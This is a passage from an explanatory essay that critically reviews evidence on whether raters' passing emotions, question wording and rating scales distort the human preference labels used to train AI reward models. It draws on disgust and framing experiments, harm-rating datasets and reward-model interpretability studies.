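Landy and Goodwin call 0.11 a plausible upper bound because many of the procedures may have produced disapproval as well as disgust. Someone watching the *Trainspotting* scene may disapprove of the addict, and someone sitting at a greasy desk may be annoyed with the experimenter for not cleaning it. Almost any experimenter who makes people feel sick without warning has mistreated them slightly. If participants carried this disapproval into the next task, the experiments would overstate the effect of disgust itself. Photographs of rotting animal corpses partly avoid this problem because they don't show anyone behaving badly.

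The bound applies only to the average across these procedures, so it doesn't rule out a larger effect in a situation the experiments rarely created, such as mild disgust with no obvious source. The distinction between disgust and annoyance wouldn't reassure a developer much either, since a rater could be annoyed about her working conditions, which would also be an incidental emotion.

Landy and Goodwin calculate that an experiment with two groups would need 2,598 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.11. The largest such experiment they found had 375.

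Fewer experiments have tested moralisation than amplification. Across 13 experiments, disgusted people judged neutral acts somewhat more harshly (average d = 0.21, interval 0.05 to 0.37). The six published experiments averaged 0.33. The seven unpublished ones averaged 0.14, which could have arisen by chance. If the effect is real, it may matter more to preference labelling than amplification does, because most AI responses contain no wrongdoing to condemn. But the evidence for it has the same problems with confounds and publication bias.

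### The replies, and another test of the bitter drink

Schnall, Haidt, Clore and Jordan replied to Landy and Goodwin in 2015 with *Landy and Goodwin Confirmed Most of Our Findings Then Drew the Wrong Conclusions*. They argued, among other things, that tastes may be especially good at influencing moral judgement. They also expected disgust to have more effect on people who don't see a connection between the feeling and the judgement. Landy and Goodwin answered with *Our Conclusions Were Tentative, but Appropriate*.

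*Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment* (Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues, 2020) combined 11 replications of Eskine's taste experiment, run at universities in the United States and Europe with 1,137 participants. Each laboratory registered its plan in advance and submitted a video of its procedure for review. Participants drank a shot of bitters, fruit punch or water, rated three of the original six stories, then drank another shot and rated the other three.

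People who drank the bitters found them disgusting, as intended, rating them 5.8 out of 7, compared with 1.4 for water and 2.0 for punch. But the average wrongness rating was 70.7 out of 100 after bitters, 68.9 after water and 71.3 after punch. The difference between bitters and water was 0.10 in Hedges' g, a version of Cohen's d adjusted for small samples, with an interval from -0.06 to 0.26. Between bitters and punch it was -0.05, with an interval from -0.19 to 0.09, so the punch drinkers were, if anything, slightly harsher.

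Eskine and colleagues reported a particularly large effect among political conservatives, based on 19 people. Ghelfi and colleagues found no sign that conservatives reacted more strongly, but their estimates for this group are imprecise because most sites had few of the 162 conservative participants.

Ghelfi and colleagues also calculated four kinds of Bayes factor for each laboratory. A Bayes factor of 3 means that the results are three times as likely if the effect exists as if it doesn't, and a factor of one third means the reverse. Three of the four kinds went against the effect in most laboratories. The fourth pooled each laboratory's data with Eskine's and favoured the effect in about half of them, which is unsurprising given how large Eskine's original result was.

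One analysis did find that participants who drank bitters judged significantly more harshly than those who drank water. It was a regression on individual participants that allowed for differences between laboratories and for political orientation. At the largest site, Brunel University London, which had 439 participants, average ratings were also higher after bitters (71.8) than after water (68.3), but they were highest after punch (73.7). Disgust can't easily explain why a pleasant drink would make people at least as harsh as a revolting one. Ghelfi and colleagues suggest that drinking anything with a flavour might be responsible.

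The difference also depended on whether participants suspected a link between the drink and their judgements. Those who suspected nothing judged more harshly after bitters (adjusted average 72.4) than after water (67.9), a significant difference. Among those who guessed at least part of the hypothesis, the water drinkers were harsher, though that difference could be due to chance. The result fits Schwarz's theory and the prediction by Schnall and her colleagues.

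I would not lean on that result, however, for two reasons.

The unsuspecting punch drinkers averaged 72.2, almost the same as the bitter drinkers, so disgust again seems unnecessary. About 61% of bitter drinkers guessed at least part of the hypothesis, compared with 39% of water drinkers, so the drink also affected who became suspicious. Random assignment made the full groups comparable, but it can't ensure that the groups remain comparable once suspicious participants are excluded.

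Ghelfi and colleagues did find a weak correlation. People who rated their drink one point more disgusting on the seven-point scale judged the stories about 0.9 points out of 100 more harshly, after adjustment for how bitter, sweet and neutral they found the drink. This might be a small effect of disgust, or it might equally mean that people who are quick to call a drink disgusting are also quick to call an act wrong.

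### Discomfort, happiness, sadness and anger

If a bad feeling does change a moral judgement, that feeling need not be disgust. Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox (2016), in *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*, compared disgust with physical discomfort. They asked 77 students to judge 12 acts while holding a gloved hand in a container of imitation vomit, ice water or lukewarm water. The imitation vomit was made from soup, beans and gluten, and the experimenters said it was real.

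The feelings made a difference only for moderate offences, such as lying to a good friend. On a scale from 0 to 7, students with a hand in lukewarm water rated these offences 3.42 on average. Those with a hand in ice water gave a significantly higher average of 4.08. Those touching the "vomit" averaged 3.62, which was not significantly higher than the lukewarm-water group. In every group, nearly everyone rated murder close to 7 and a walk in the park close to 0.

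This pattern fits the constructed-preference view that feelings should matter most where people have no settled opinion. But ratings near the end of a scale have little room to move, so the experiment can't show that opinions about murder were unaffected. The ice water also produced somewhat more discomfort than the vomit produced disgust, so the difference between their effects may be due to intensity. Olatunji and colleagues averaged each wrongness rating with a rating of how "negative" the act was, and a person with a freezing hand might find things more negative without finding them more immoral. In a second experiment, students touching imitation vomit recommended harsher punishment for purity violations than for other wrongs, while those with a hand in ice water did the opposite. That supports a selective effect of disgust that does not appear in the average across Landy and Goodwin's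 experiments.

In *Effects of incidental emotions on moral dilemma judgments*, Gawronski, Conway and colleagues (2018) studied happiness, sadness and anger in six experiments with 727 participants. They used dilemmas in which an act would serve the greater good but might break a moral norm, such as the rule against killing. A person who refuses to act may care about the norm, give little weight to the good consequences, or simply prefer to do nothing. Gawronski and colleagues used a statistical model that estimates these influences separately.

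Happiness made people less sensitive to moral norms. It did not change their sensitivity to consequences or their general preference for doing nothing. Sadness and anger had no significant effect on any of the three.

The result for sadness is some evidence against the view that raters' emotional states affect their labels. But six experiments with about 120 people each could easily miss an effect as small as d = 0.11. Participants also judged whether to break a rule for the greater good, and the experiments did not measure the preference for comforting responses that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict.

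A bigger difference between the experiments and rating work is how long the emotion lasts. According to Olatunji and colleagues, the sadness produced by a film or a memory typically lasts less than ten minutes. The laboratory results may not apply to a rater who has spent three weeks reading messages from people in crisis.

### Whether individual differences hide the effect

The average effect could also be near zero because disgust makes some people harsher and others more lenient. Ong, Mullette-Gillman, Kwok and Lim reported something like this in 2014. They flashed disgusted faces too briefly for participants to notice, then asked how wrong it was to kill one person to save several. After the faces, people highly sensitive to disgust judged the killing less wrong, while less sensitive people judged it more wrong.

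If that held generally, a mood could change many individual labels without changing the average much. But the evidence is thin. Ong and colleagues tested three groups of 21, 27 and 26 people, and self-reported disgust rose during the experiment even among people who saw neutral faces.

Other researchers have proposed that disgust mainly affects people who control their attention poorly, struggle to tell their emotions apart, or score low on mindfulness. Each proposal is plausible but comes from too few experiments for Landy and Goodwin to test it. The more characteristics researchers measure, the more likely one is to appear to matter by chance. Private body consciousness has been tested better than most, and a 2016 replication by Johnson and colleagues found no evidence that it strengthened the effect of disgust.

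A direct replication did not reproduce Schnall's finding that washing one's hands after a disgusting film softens moral judgement. The original experiment had 43 participants and found an effect of d = 0.85. The replication had 126 participants and a 99% chance of detecting an effect that size, but found d = -0.02.

In *What Does Disgust Have to Do With Moral Judgment?* (2025), Landy still treats the wider question as open. He presents the debate as a thesis and an antithesis and offers several ways to reconcile the conflicting findings. His review also covers questions that experiments on incidental disgust can't answer, such as whether easily disgusted people are harsher in general and whether wrongdoing itself disgusts people. Both could be true even if a bad smell changes no one's verdict. The narrower result matters more for preference labels. Passing disgust has at most a small average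 effect on moral judgement, and the better experiments can't reliably distinguish that effect from zero.

### Emotion in the text

A recent experiment with language models seems to show much stronger effects. Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, added emotions to descriptions of everyday conduct. "Buying a purebred puppy" became "Feeling joy, I am buying a purebred puppy" in one version and "Feeling remorse, I am buying a purebred puppy" in another. Seven language models rated the moral acceptability of the original and both altered versions from 1 to 7.

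Positive emotions generally raised the models' ratings of 4,678 contested situations from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and negative emotions often lowered them. The size of the change varied greatly between models. Ratings from Qwen-3-8B, a small model, changed by +1.21 points for positive emotions and -1.15 for negative ones. GPT-5.1's ratings changed by only +0.12 and -0.24, and Gemini-3-Flash's fell slightly in both cases.

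Saim and Jiang also used 1,008 claims about what people deserve, in groups of four, each with two reasonable and two unreasonable versions of the same claim. For example, it is reasonable to expect a boyfriend to pay for dinner because it is your birthday, but not because you cheated on him. In up to 20% of groups, adding an emotion reversed which pair had the higher average rating. That maximum comes from one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, with negative emotions. For GPT-5.1 the figure was 3 or 4%.

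Some of these reversals may have little to do with emotion. Saim and Jiang counted any change from a model's original order, which would include cases where the model started with the wrong order and corrected it. They didn't test the effect of adding an unemotional phrase, so they can't say how often any small edit would reverse the order. They also prompted the models to consider how much the emotions changed the acceptability of each situation, which was close to asking for different ratings.

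Four human annotators rated 100 of the Reddit situations in all three versions. Their average rating was 3.82 for the originals, 4.02 with a positive emotion and 4.07 with a negative one. Only one annotator followed the pattern typical of the models. Saim and Jiang conclude that people do not show the models' systematic shift, but four annotators are too few to show how people in general respond. The annotators did react to some emotions, and all four found conduct more acceptable when the narrator felt remorse, as many of the models did.

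The emotion here belongs to the narrator and is part of what the annotator or model is judging, so none of this tests the reader's mood. Someone who cuts off a relative "out of anger" has given a reason for doing it, and a reader may reasonably take that reason into account. Saim and Jiang cite Schwarz's theory to support their design, but it concerns people who mistake their own feelings for a reaction to something else. How a rater responds to emotional words in the text need not depend on the rater's own mood.

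The experiment is more relevant to AI feedback. If a small model supplies the labels, they might depend partly on the feelings the text expresses. Replacing human raters would then remove the problem of their moods but leave the labels sensitive to emotional wording.

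## Whether wording changes the preferences raters give

Laboratory evidence for an effect of wording is stronger than the evidence for an effect of disgust. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. A second group read about the same programmes described in terms of deaths, and only 22% chose the certain option, which was now worded as 400 people dying.

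The Many Labs project repeated the experiment in 2014 with more than 6,000 participants and found an effect of about d = 0.6, roughly half the size of the original. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) pooled 146 experiments that described moral choices by either their good or their bad outcomes. The average effect was d = 0.50 when different people saw the two descriptions, and 0.22 after a correction for publication bias. The corrected effect is small, but a similar correction eliminated the published effect of disgust.

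Some of the framing effect may come from what the wording implies. David Mandel argued in 2014 that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which makes the certain option sound better than it is. He found that the effect disappeared when the description said "exactly 200". If he is right, the two groups were answering slightly different questions. The same doubt applies to most of the evidence on AI raters, because researchers have to decide which changes in wording preserve the meaning.

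### Whether expertise helps

Developers increasingly hire specialists as raters, so it matters whether people who know a subject well are less easily swayed by how questions are presented. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested professional philosophers, who are practised at reasoning about moral dilemmas. They varied the order of familiar cases, such as diverting a runaway trolley from five people towards one, or pushing a man in front of it. The order changed the philosophers' judgements roughly as much as it changed other people's, and it also changed which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

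Their follow-up, *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), added a version of the disease problem. Philosophers were as susceptible to its wording as academics in other fields. Making people wait and think about other ways of describing the case did not reduce the effect. The effects were also no smaller among people who said they were experts on the issue or had held a stable opinion on it before the experiment.

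The constructed-preference view predicts that wording should matter little to someone who has already made up her mind, so the result for stable opinions is some evidence against it. Its supporters could reply that people are poor judges of how settled their opinions are. Philosophers design these dilemmas so that there are good reasons for either choice, and the results may not apply to comparisons with a clear answer, such as between working code and code that crashes.

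### Changing only the question

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested the wording of the question asked of people who make pairwise comparisons. Subjects compared short paths taken by a vehicle on a grid, rather than text. Each move subtracted one point, each coin added one, and reaching the destination added 50. The researchers taught subjects this scoring system beforehand so that they could check whether a reward learned from the labels matched it.

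The experiment relies on there being more than one sensible way to compare two unfinished paths. Suppose a vehicle makes four moves on each path. On Path A it drives away from the destination and picks up three coins, while on Path B it drives straight towards the destination and picks up none. Path A has the better total so far, at -1 against -4. But the vehicle on Path A now needs eight more moves to finish than the vehicle on Path B, so it will end up five points worse off if no other coins are in reach. Someone who compares the points earned within each path, called partial return, prefers A. Someone who compares how far each path departs from the best possible driving, called regret, prefers B. Either quantity can replace the response scores in the Bradley-Terry formula.

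Three groups, each with nine people, answered different questions. One group answered the neutral question "Which path do you prefer?" Another answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which should favour partial return. The last answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?", which should favour regret.

In a follow-up with ten people per group, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added tunnels that moved the vehicle to a random place on the grid. A good decision could now turn out badly by chance, so regret no longer matched the change in the score a driver could expect. They wrote a new question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", to direct people to that expected change.

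| Question | Version of the task | Did choices move towards the intended rule? | Was the learned reward better than with the neutral question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better immediate outcomes | Without tunnels | Yes, slightly (p < 0.05) | Yes |
| Better decision-making | Without tunnels | Slightly, not significant | Yes |
| Prefer to start with | With tunnels | Slightly, not significant | Yes |
| Better decision-making | With tunnels | No clear movement | Mixed |

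To judge the learned reward, the researchers split the labels into training sets of various sizes, fitted a reward function to each and computed the best way to drive under it. They then counted how often that driving was close to the best possible under the true scoring system. Changing the question usually raised this count, but they compared the curves by eye and reported no significance test.

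Wording had a weak effect on the choices themselves. Only one question shifted them significantly in the intended direction. The "start with" question shifted them significantly towards regret, which it was not written to favour. The tests compared labels for matching pairs of paths, and with nine or ten people in a group, one or two subjects with unusual habits could account for part of a difference. Teaching people to calculate partial return or regret before they labelled paths on the same grid had a clearer effect (p < 0.01 for both), with ten people per group.

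A measured shift in labels is not enough to predict how the learned reward will change. The decision-making question improved the learned reward without significantly changing people's choices. Training people to follow partial return shifted their choices strongly towards that rule, but the reward learned from those choices was worse than the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the worse reward to a technical difficulty in recovering a reward from partial returns.

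This may also not have been a framing effect. "Better immediate outcomes" and "better decision-making" are different criteria, as the two paths above show, so a subject can pick A for one and B for the other while understanding both questions. The experiment shows that a developer who words the question loosely may collect answers to a question she didn't mean to ask, but it doesn't show that people change their answers when two wordings mean the same thing. The authors expect their methods to matter most for tasks with many steps, since the rules they compare largely coincide when a language model gives a single response.

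### Instructions and the order of items

Studies of other annotation work have involved more people and used text. In *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), Kern, Eckman and colleagues asked people to mark tweets as hate speech or offensive language. They randomly assigned annotators to five versions of the task, which varied the order of the two questions and whether they appeared on the same screen. The share of tweets marked as hateful or offensive differed considerably between versions, as did the predictions of language models trained on each version's labels. In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (2024), Beck, Eckman and colleagues found that annotators' judgements also depended on the order of the tweets.

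These are closer to framing in the strict sense than the grid experiment is, because the tweets and definitions stayed the same. But they concern labels for single items, and a drift that affected both responses in a pair equally would not change which one a rater chose.

Other instructions alter a label by adding information. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019) reports that annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when told it was probably written in African American English. A phrase that sounds aggressive in one dialect may be friendly in another, so the annotators may have changed their labels because they understood the tweet better, which a developer would want.

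Raters' beliefs about the purpose of their work can also affect their answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Treiman and colleagues in which people changed their answers when they thought the answers would train a learning system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm. In one, people playing the ultimatum game rejected more unfair offers when told that their choices would train an AI. Labels given for this reason reflect how raters think an AI ought to behave, which may differ from what they would otherwise choose. Whether this distorts the labels depends on which of the two the developer wants to measure.

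Broad principles also leave raters a lot of discretion. According to Buyl and colleagues, raters apply principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness in different ways. A new sentence in the guidelines can therefore change many labels by settling a point that raters had each decided for themselves.

The effects of order are easier to deal with than those of wording. If raters choose the response on the left slightly too often, a developer can put each kind of response on the left half the time, which turns the bias into noise. She can also shuffle the order of the items. But the question is usually worded the same way for every label in a dataset, so any slant from the wording remains unless the developer asks the question in more than one way.

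### The same rater, the same exchange

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in ratings other researchers had collected. Part of their evidence concerns preference labelling directly because it comes from PRISM, the dataset in which people rated language model responses on a slider. They compared ratings the same person had given to nearly the same thing, and called a pair inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100.

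One participant typed "Hello" three times, received the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" each time, and rated it 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 89 and then 15 to the same accurate explanation of whether you can bury a geocache, a container that people hide for others to find. A third gave 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

It is hard to say how common such cases are. Ghafouri and colleagues searched for similar items by using a small language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with related meanings get similar embeddings. They reported 683 closely matched pairs and classed 136 of them (20%) as inconsistent. Only 65 of these 136 had identical responses as well as identical prompts. In most of the rest, the rater had seen the same prompt with a different response, so giving a different score was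 not inconsistent.

In a robustness check with a much larger pool, the team found that about 55% of pairs were inconsistent. The figure was nearly the same whether they required identical prompts or only loosely similar ones, which they take as reassuring. But this stability could also mean that the pool contained many different responses to the same prompt. PRISM participants rated up to four models' responses to each opening message, and a search that matches prompts would pair those responses. The 55% would then partly measure how often people thought one response was better than another.

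For a stricter test, the team kept only cases where the prompt, the response and the model were identical. This left 44 pairs of ratings, and the two ratings in a pair differed by 35 points on average. The team classed 25 pairs as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artefacts and one as a genuine preference that had not yet settled. In one of the artefacts, the model merely repeated the user's message and received a 47 one time and a 1 the other.

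Ghafouri and colleagues classified all 18 disagreements about greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, but none of those about subjective or value-laden content. They see this as support for their taxonomy, but the pattern is partly built in because they used the type of content to help classify the disagreements. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify the cases differently. Since they selected the 44 pairs for being inconsistent, the pairs can't show how often people answer consistently.

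The different scores for the same greeting may also be less absurd than they look. A person might give "Hi there! How can I help you today?" a 10 when it appears next to three warmer or funnier replies, and later give it 100 when the others are worse. The slider showed no number, which makes it harder to repeat a score exactly. Ratings that depend on the neighbouring responses are a poor measure of how good a greeting is in itself, but they may still rank the responses on the screen in the order the person prefers.

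### Different words for the same request

Repeated ratings of identical text can reveal instability, but they can't show that wording caused it. To examine the effect of wording, Ghafouri and colleagues used a dataset from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people recruited online rated how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. A question about the weather in Seattle marked the bottom of the scale, and a question about trafficking children marked the top. Participants rated users' requests without seeing any responses, so this is safety annotation rather than preference labelling.

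Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues used embeddings, with a looser threshold than before, to find seven pairs of similar prompts. One researcher judged that three of these pairs were the same request in different words. A participant's two ratings for such a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

| Pair judged equivalent | Average ratings | Within 15 points | More than 30 points apart |
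|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 89.0% | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 63.3% | 22.2% |
| Overriding safety systems in a nuclear reactor | 79.6 and 64.7 | 58.2% | 24.2% |

The most extreme participant gave one reactor prompt 100 and the other 0. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that people were responding to surface wording, and so were constructing their preferences as they answered.

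In two of the three pairs, both prompts received almost the same average rating. Many people rated the two app prompts far apart, but the differences went about equally in both directions, so they would largely cancel out in the average of a hundred raters. Only the reactor pair shows a shift in one direction, which collecting more labels can't remove.

The two reactor prompts may not be equivalent. One asks how to raise the reactor's activity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the other asks how to maximise its power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. Both are dangerous, but the first sounds more like sabotage and the second more like a reckless attempt to produce electricity, so a rater could reasonably think one is worse.

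The way Li and colleagues made the prompts strengthens this doubt. They gave a language model several thousand starting prompts and had it write 11 versions of each, rising in steps from completely harmless to unmistakably harmful. They then kept at most two versions of each starting prompt. Two closely matched prompts probably came from the same starting prompt, which would mean the model wrote them to differ in harm. People's average ratings tended to rise with the intended harm level, with a rank correlation of 0.59, where 1 would be a perfect match in order.

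The app prompts show how hard it is to decide whether two prompts differ only in wording. One asks how a security researcher would look for weaknesses "without exploiting them". The other comes from someone studying penetration testing, the practice of attacking a system with permission to find its flaws, and asks for detailed steps. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this difference as mere wording. Yet in another pair, about objects people use to injure themselves, they treat a stated wish to avoid the risks as a real difference that should lower the harm rating. By that standard, "without exploiting them" should also count as a real difference.

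The Goldman Sachs prompts also differ in substance. One is about the degrees senior executives usually hold, and the other is about the chief executive's own education. People gave both low ratings because neither is harmful.

For the other four pairs, Ghafouri and colleagues expected one prompt in each pair to be rated higher. In 7.9% of cases, a participant rated the supposedly milder prompt more than 15 points higher. One participant gave 100 to a request for a description of children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. Those ratings are hard to defend as a considered judgement. They may have resulted from a slip of the slider or a moment's inattention, although the researchers say that inconsistencies persisted among participants who passed attention checks.

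The main limitation of this analysis is that PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, so we can't tell how much ratings would vary without a change in wording. Between the two wordings of the reactor prompt, 24% of people moved by more than 30 points. The effect of wording is modest if 15% would move that far when rating the same wording twice, but large if almost nobody would.

### The survey of fifteen people

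Ghafouri and colleagues also ran their own survey, in which 15 participants rated both prompts in each of two pairs from PluriHarms, including the pair about finding weaknesses in an app. The average rating shifted by 17.7 points between wordings, but the difference was significant for only one of the pairs (p = 0.025). The average effect size was 0.64, almost three times the corrected figure for moral framing, though an estimate from so few people and pairs is very imprecise.

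They add that about 13% of participants, which would be two of the 15, moved by 15 points or more on at least one pair. This is hard to reconcile with the average shift of 17.7 points. If the other 13 always moved by less than 15 points, then either nearly all of them moved by just under 15 in the same direction, or the two moved across most of the scale. In the second case, the result would depend on two people.

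The survey also included a variation more directly relevant to preference labelling, in which only the question changed. For the same response to someone worried about ageing parents who kept falling, one version asked "How much do you like this answer?" and the other "How much do you prefer this response?" The authors report no separate result for this variation.

They do suggest how developers could build such tests into their work. A developer would show different raters different wordings of the same question and compare the average answers. One of their examples pairs "Is this response helpful?" with "Does this response assist the user effectively?", and another pairs harmfulness with danger. The second is less convincing, because an insult can be harmful without being dangerous. A developer would need other people to check that two wordings mean the same thing before blaming raters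 for answering them differently.

### Whether inconsistent raters change the verdict

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the least consistent raters flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts and shifts the average rating by 13.2 points.

Here, inconsistency means variation in a participant's ratings within a theme, rather than a difference between two ratings of similar prompts. The team had three language models sort the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For each participant, they divided the spread of ratings within a theme by the spread in random sets of prompts that the participant had rated. A ratio near 1 means that the ratings within a theme varied as much as the participant's ratings in general. Most participants' ratios were below 1, so their ratings followed the themes to some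 extent.

However, ratings that vary widely within a theme can be a sign of careful reading. Suppose that five prompts about self-harm range from a student's question about prevention to a request for methods. One rater gives them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, which has a variance of 800. Another finds the whole subject alarming and gives 90, 95, 100, 100 and 100, with a variance of 16. If both raters' scores have a variance of 900 on random sets of prompts, the ratios of within-theme variance to random-set variance are about 0.89 and 0.02. The first rater counts as highly inconsistent, though she may have judged each prompt on its merits. This is likely in PluriHarms because Li and colleagues chose prompts at many levels of harm.

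The example also suggests why the less consistent raters seemed more lenient. The correlation between a participant's ratio and their average harm rating was -0.65. Because the scale stops at 100, people who rate harmful themes severely will bunch their scores near the top. Dividing by each person's general spread removes only some of this effect, because the harmless prompts in the random sets still spread their scores out. The correlation may therefore be partly due to the scale's upper limit, and it can't show that people with unstable opinions are more permissive.

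The 13.2 points are the gap between the average ratings of the more consistent half of participants and the less consistent half. If the halves are equal in size, removing one moves the overall average by half that gap, or about 6.6 points.

The appendix says the team counted flipped verdicts by repeatedly drawing five raters for each prompt and taking a majority vote on whether its harm was above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half of raters changed the verdict for 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. Seventeen of 150 prompts is 11.3%. The two counts total 28, or 18.7%, so the published figure may combine them. It would also fit 17 of about 91 prompts, if the analysis covered only some of the dataset.

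Even 17 flips would matter to a developer who relies on five raters per prompt. But the more consistent half also gave ratings 13 points higher, and any stricter group of raters would push borderline prompts past the threshold. A fair comparison would remove raters who were as strict as those kept but less consistent, or as lenient as those discarded but more consistent. The result shows that the choice of raters affects the verdict on close cases, but not that the discarded raters lacked real opinions.

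The team could not identify these raters from their backgrounds either. Age, education, politics and personality explained almost none of the variation in the ratios, so raters can't easily be screened by these traits. This result would also be expected if the ratio mostly reflects how people used the scale for particular themes.

### Reward models and the words "best" and "worst"

If the wording of a question slants the labels, reward models might show traces of that slant. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) found a possible trace in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They gave ten publicly available reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every word and word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer (roughly 128,000 or 256,000, depending on the model). They then asked for the "best" and the "worst"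 thing ever.

The analysis of the scores used a word list, common in psychology, that grades words from -5 for very negative to 5 for very positive. When the prompt asked for the best thing, going from a mildly positive word to a very positive one changed the score more than going from a mildly negative word to a very negative one. Nine of the ten models showed this pattern. When the prompt asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed on average, but only in five of the models.

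Many words scored badly as answers to both the "best" and the "worst" question, and a few, such as "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both. The scores for "worst" were therefore not simply the scores for "best" reversed.

Christian and colleagues compare this with an experiment on holidays. People asked which of two trips they would prefer tended to pick the one with more attractive features. That trip also had more drawbacks, and people asked which trip they would cancel tended to pick it too. This is the laboratory result most like a pairwise comparison, but the Many Labs 2 project did not reproduce the effect when it repeated a related problem about child custody with several thousand people. Christian and colleagues suggest that reward models may distinguish poorly between bad responses if raters are always asked which response is better and never which is worse. That would be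 a problem for safety, where a developer needs to know which bad response is more dangerous.

Their experiment can't establish this, because they changed the user's prompt and not the question raters were asked. "Love" is a good answer to one prompt and a strange answer to the other, so a reward model should score it differently. The asymmetry could also arise with perfect raters. If somebody asks for the best thing ever, the difference between "love" and "cake" matters, but the difference between "murder" and "traffic" matters little, since both are wrong. If they ask for the worst thing ever, the negative words are the plausible answers, so differences among them matter more. A word fragment, such as a piece of computer code, is a bad answer to either prompt. To test the suggestion, researchers would have to collect labels for the same pairs with both questions, train a reward model on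 each set, and compare the models.

A reward model's sensitivity to wording may also come from the language model it is built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models built on Meta's Llama models with others built on Google's Gemma models. Given positive prompts, the Llama-based reward models ranked words about achievement, such as "success", relatively higher, while the Gemma-based ones favored words about relationships, such as "friends". With negative prompts, this pattern reversed. The difference between the two families persisted when the researchers trained reward models on both with identical preference data, so raters could not have caused it.

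The same reversal between positive and negative prompts appeared in the original Llama and Gemma models, before anyone had trained them on preference labels. A reward model could therefore have learned from ordinary text to treat "best" and "worst" differently, regardless of how its raters' question was worded.

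## How the response scale lets a shift through or hides it

Mood or wording can affect a reward model only by changing what raters record, and the response format limits what they can record. If disgust lowers a rater's opinion of a response by three points out of 100, a slider will usually show the drop, but a choice between "acceptable" and "unacceptable" usually won't.

Simple arithmetic shows how much of a shift in raters' judgments appears in the labels under each response format. Nobody has measured how incidental emotion affects preference labels, so the size of the shift has to be taken from moral psychology.

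### What cancels in a comparison

Call a rater's opinion of a response, at the moment she judges it, the response's felt value. It has four parts:

felt value = quality + common shift + differential shift + noise

Quality here means the labeler's average opinion of a response in her ordinary state, whether or not that opinion is correct. A common shift changes her judgement of both responses in a pair by the same amount, while a differential shift changes her judgement of one more than the other. Noise covers slips and whims that follow no pattern.

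Let q1 and q2 be the qualities, c the common shift, k the extra shift that only Response 1 receives, and e1 and e2 the noise. Then

value of Response 1 = q1 + c + k + e1

value of Response 2 = q2 + c + e2

The rater chooses Response 1 if its value is higher, so her choice depends on the difference between the two:

(q1 - q2) + k + (e1 - e2)

The common shift has disappeared, however large it was, and the differential shift remains in full.

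In the stolen food example, suppose the rater would ordinarily give the locked box 70 out of 100 and the rotten sandwich 30. If queasiness lowers every rating by five points, the scores become 65 and 25, and the gap is still 40. If it lowers the sandwich's score by another ten points because the sandwich involves rotten food, the gap grows to 50. She chooses the box in all three cases. The extra ten-point drop would change her choice only if she had initially preferred the sandwich by less than ten points.

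The state-dependent formula that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose has the same property, so their hypothesis requires a differential shift.

Participants in disgust experiments judged one act at a time, so the results don't directly show how much of disgust's effect is common to different acts. But Landy and Goodwin found almost the same average effect for purity violations as for other wrongs, which suggests that disgust shifts judgements of different wrongs by similar amounts. If so, most of an already small effect would cancel when a rater compares two objectionable responses. The few experiments in which disgust affected some kinds of wrong more than others suggest that less of it would cancel.

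### When separate ratings become pairs

Developers sometimes collect absolute ratings and later convert them into pairwise comparisons, counting the response with the higher score as the preferred one. If a rater scored both responses in the same sitting, the common shift cancels as before. If she scored Response 1 on a calm morning and Response 2 just after the question about maggots, only the second score contains c. The difference between the scores is then

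(q1 - q2) - c + (e1 - e2)

Suppose a rater would ordinarily give two responses 60 each, but queasiness lowers her scores by five points. If she scores Response 1 when she feels well and Response 2 when she is queasy, she gives them 60 and 55. When those scores are converted into a preference pair, Response 1 is labeled as the one she prefers. If she had compared the two side by side in either mood, she would have rated them equally good. The same thing happens when two raters in different moods each score one of the responses.

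A mood-driven shift in scores does less harm if raters' moods vary randomly across the responses they score. The shift will then favour Response 1 in some pairs and Response 2 in others, which adds noise. It becomes a bias when raters tend to be in a particular mood when they score a particular kind of response. For example, a team might score refusals in the afternoon, after a morning of sorting abusive messages, and score ordinary answers on other days. Converting those scores into preference pairs would then make refusals look worse than they are.

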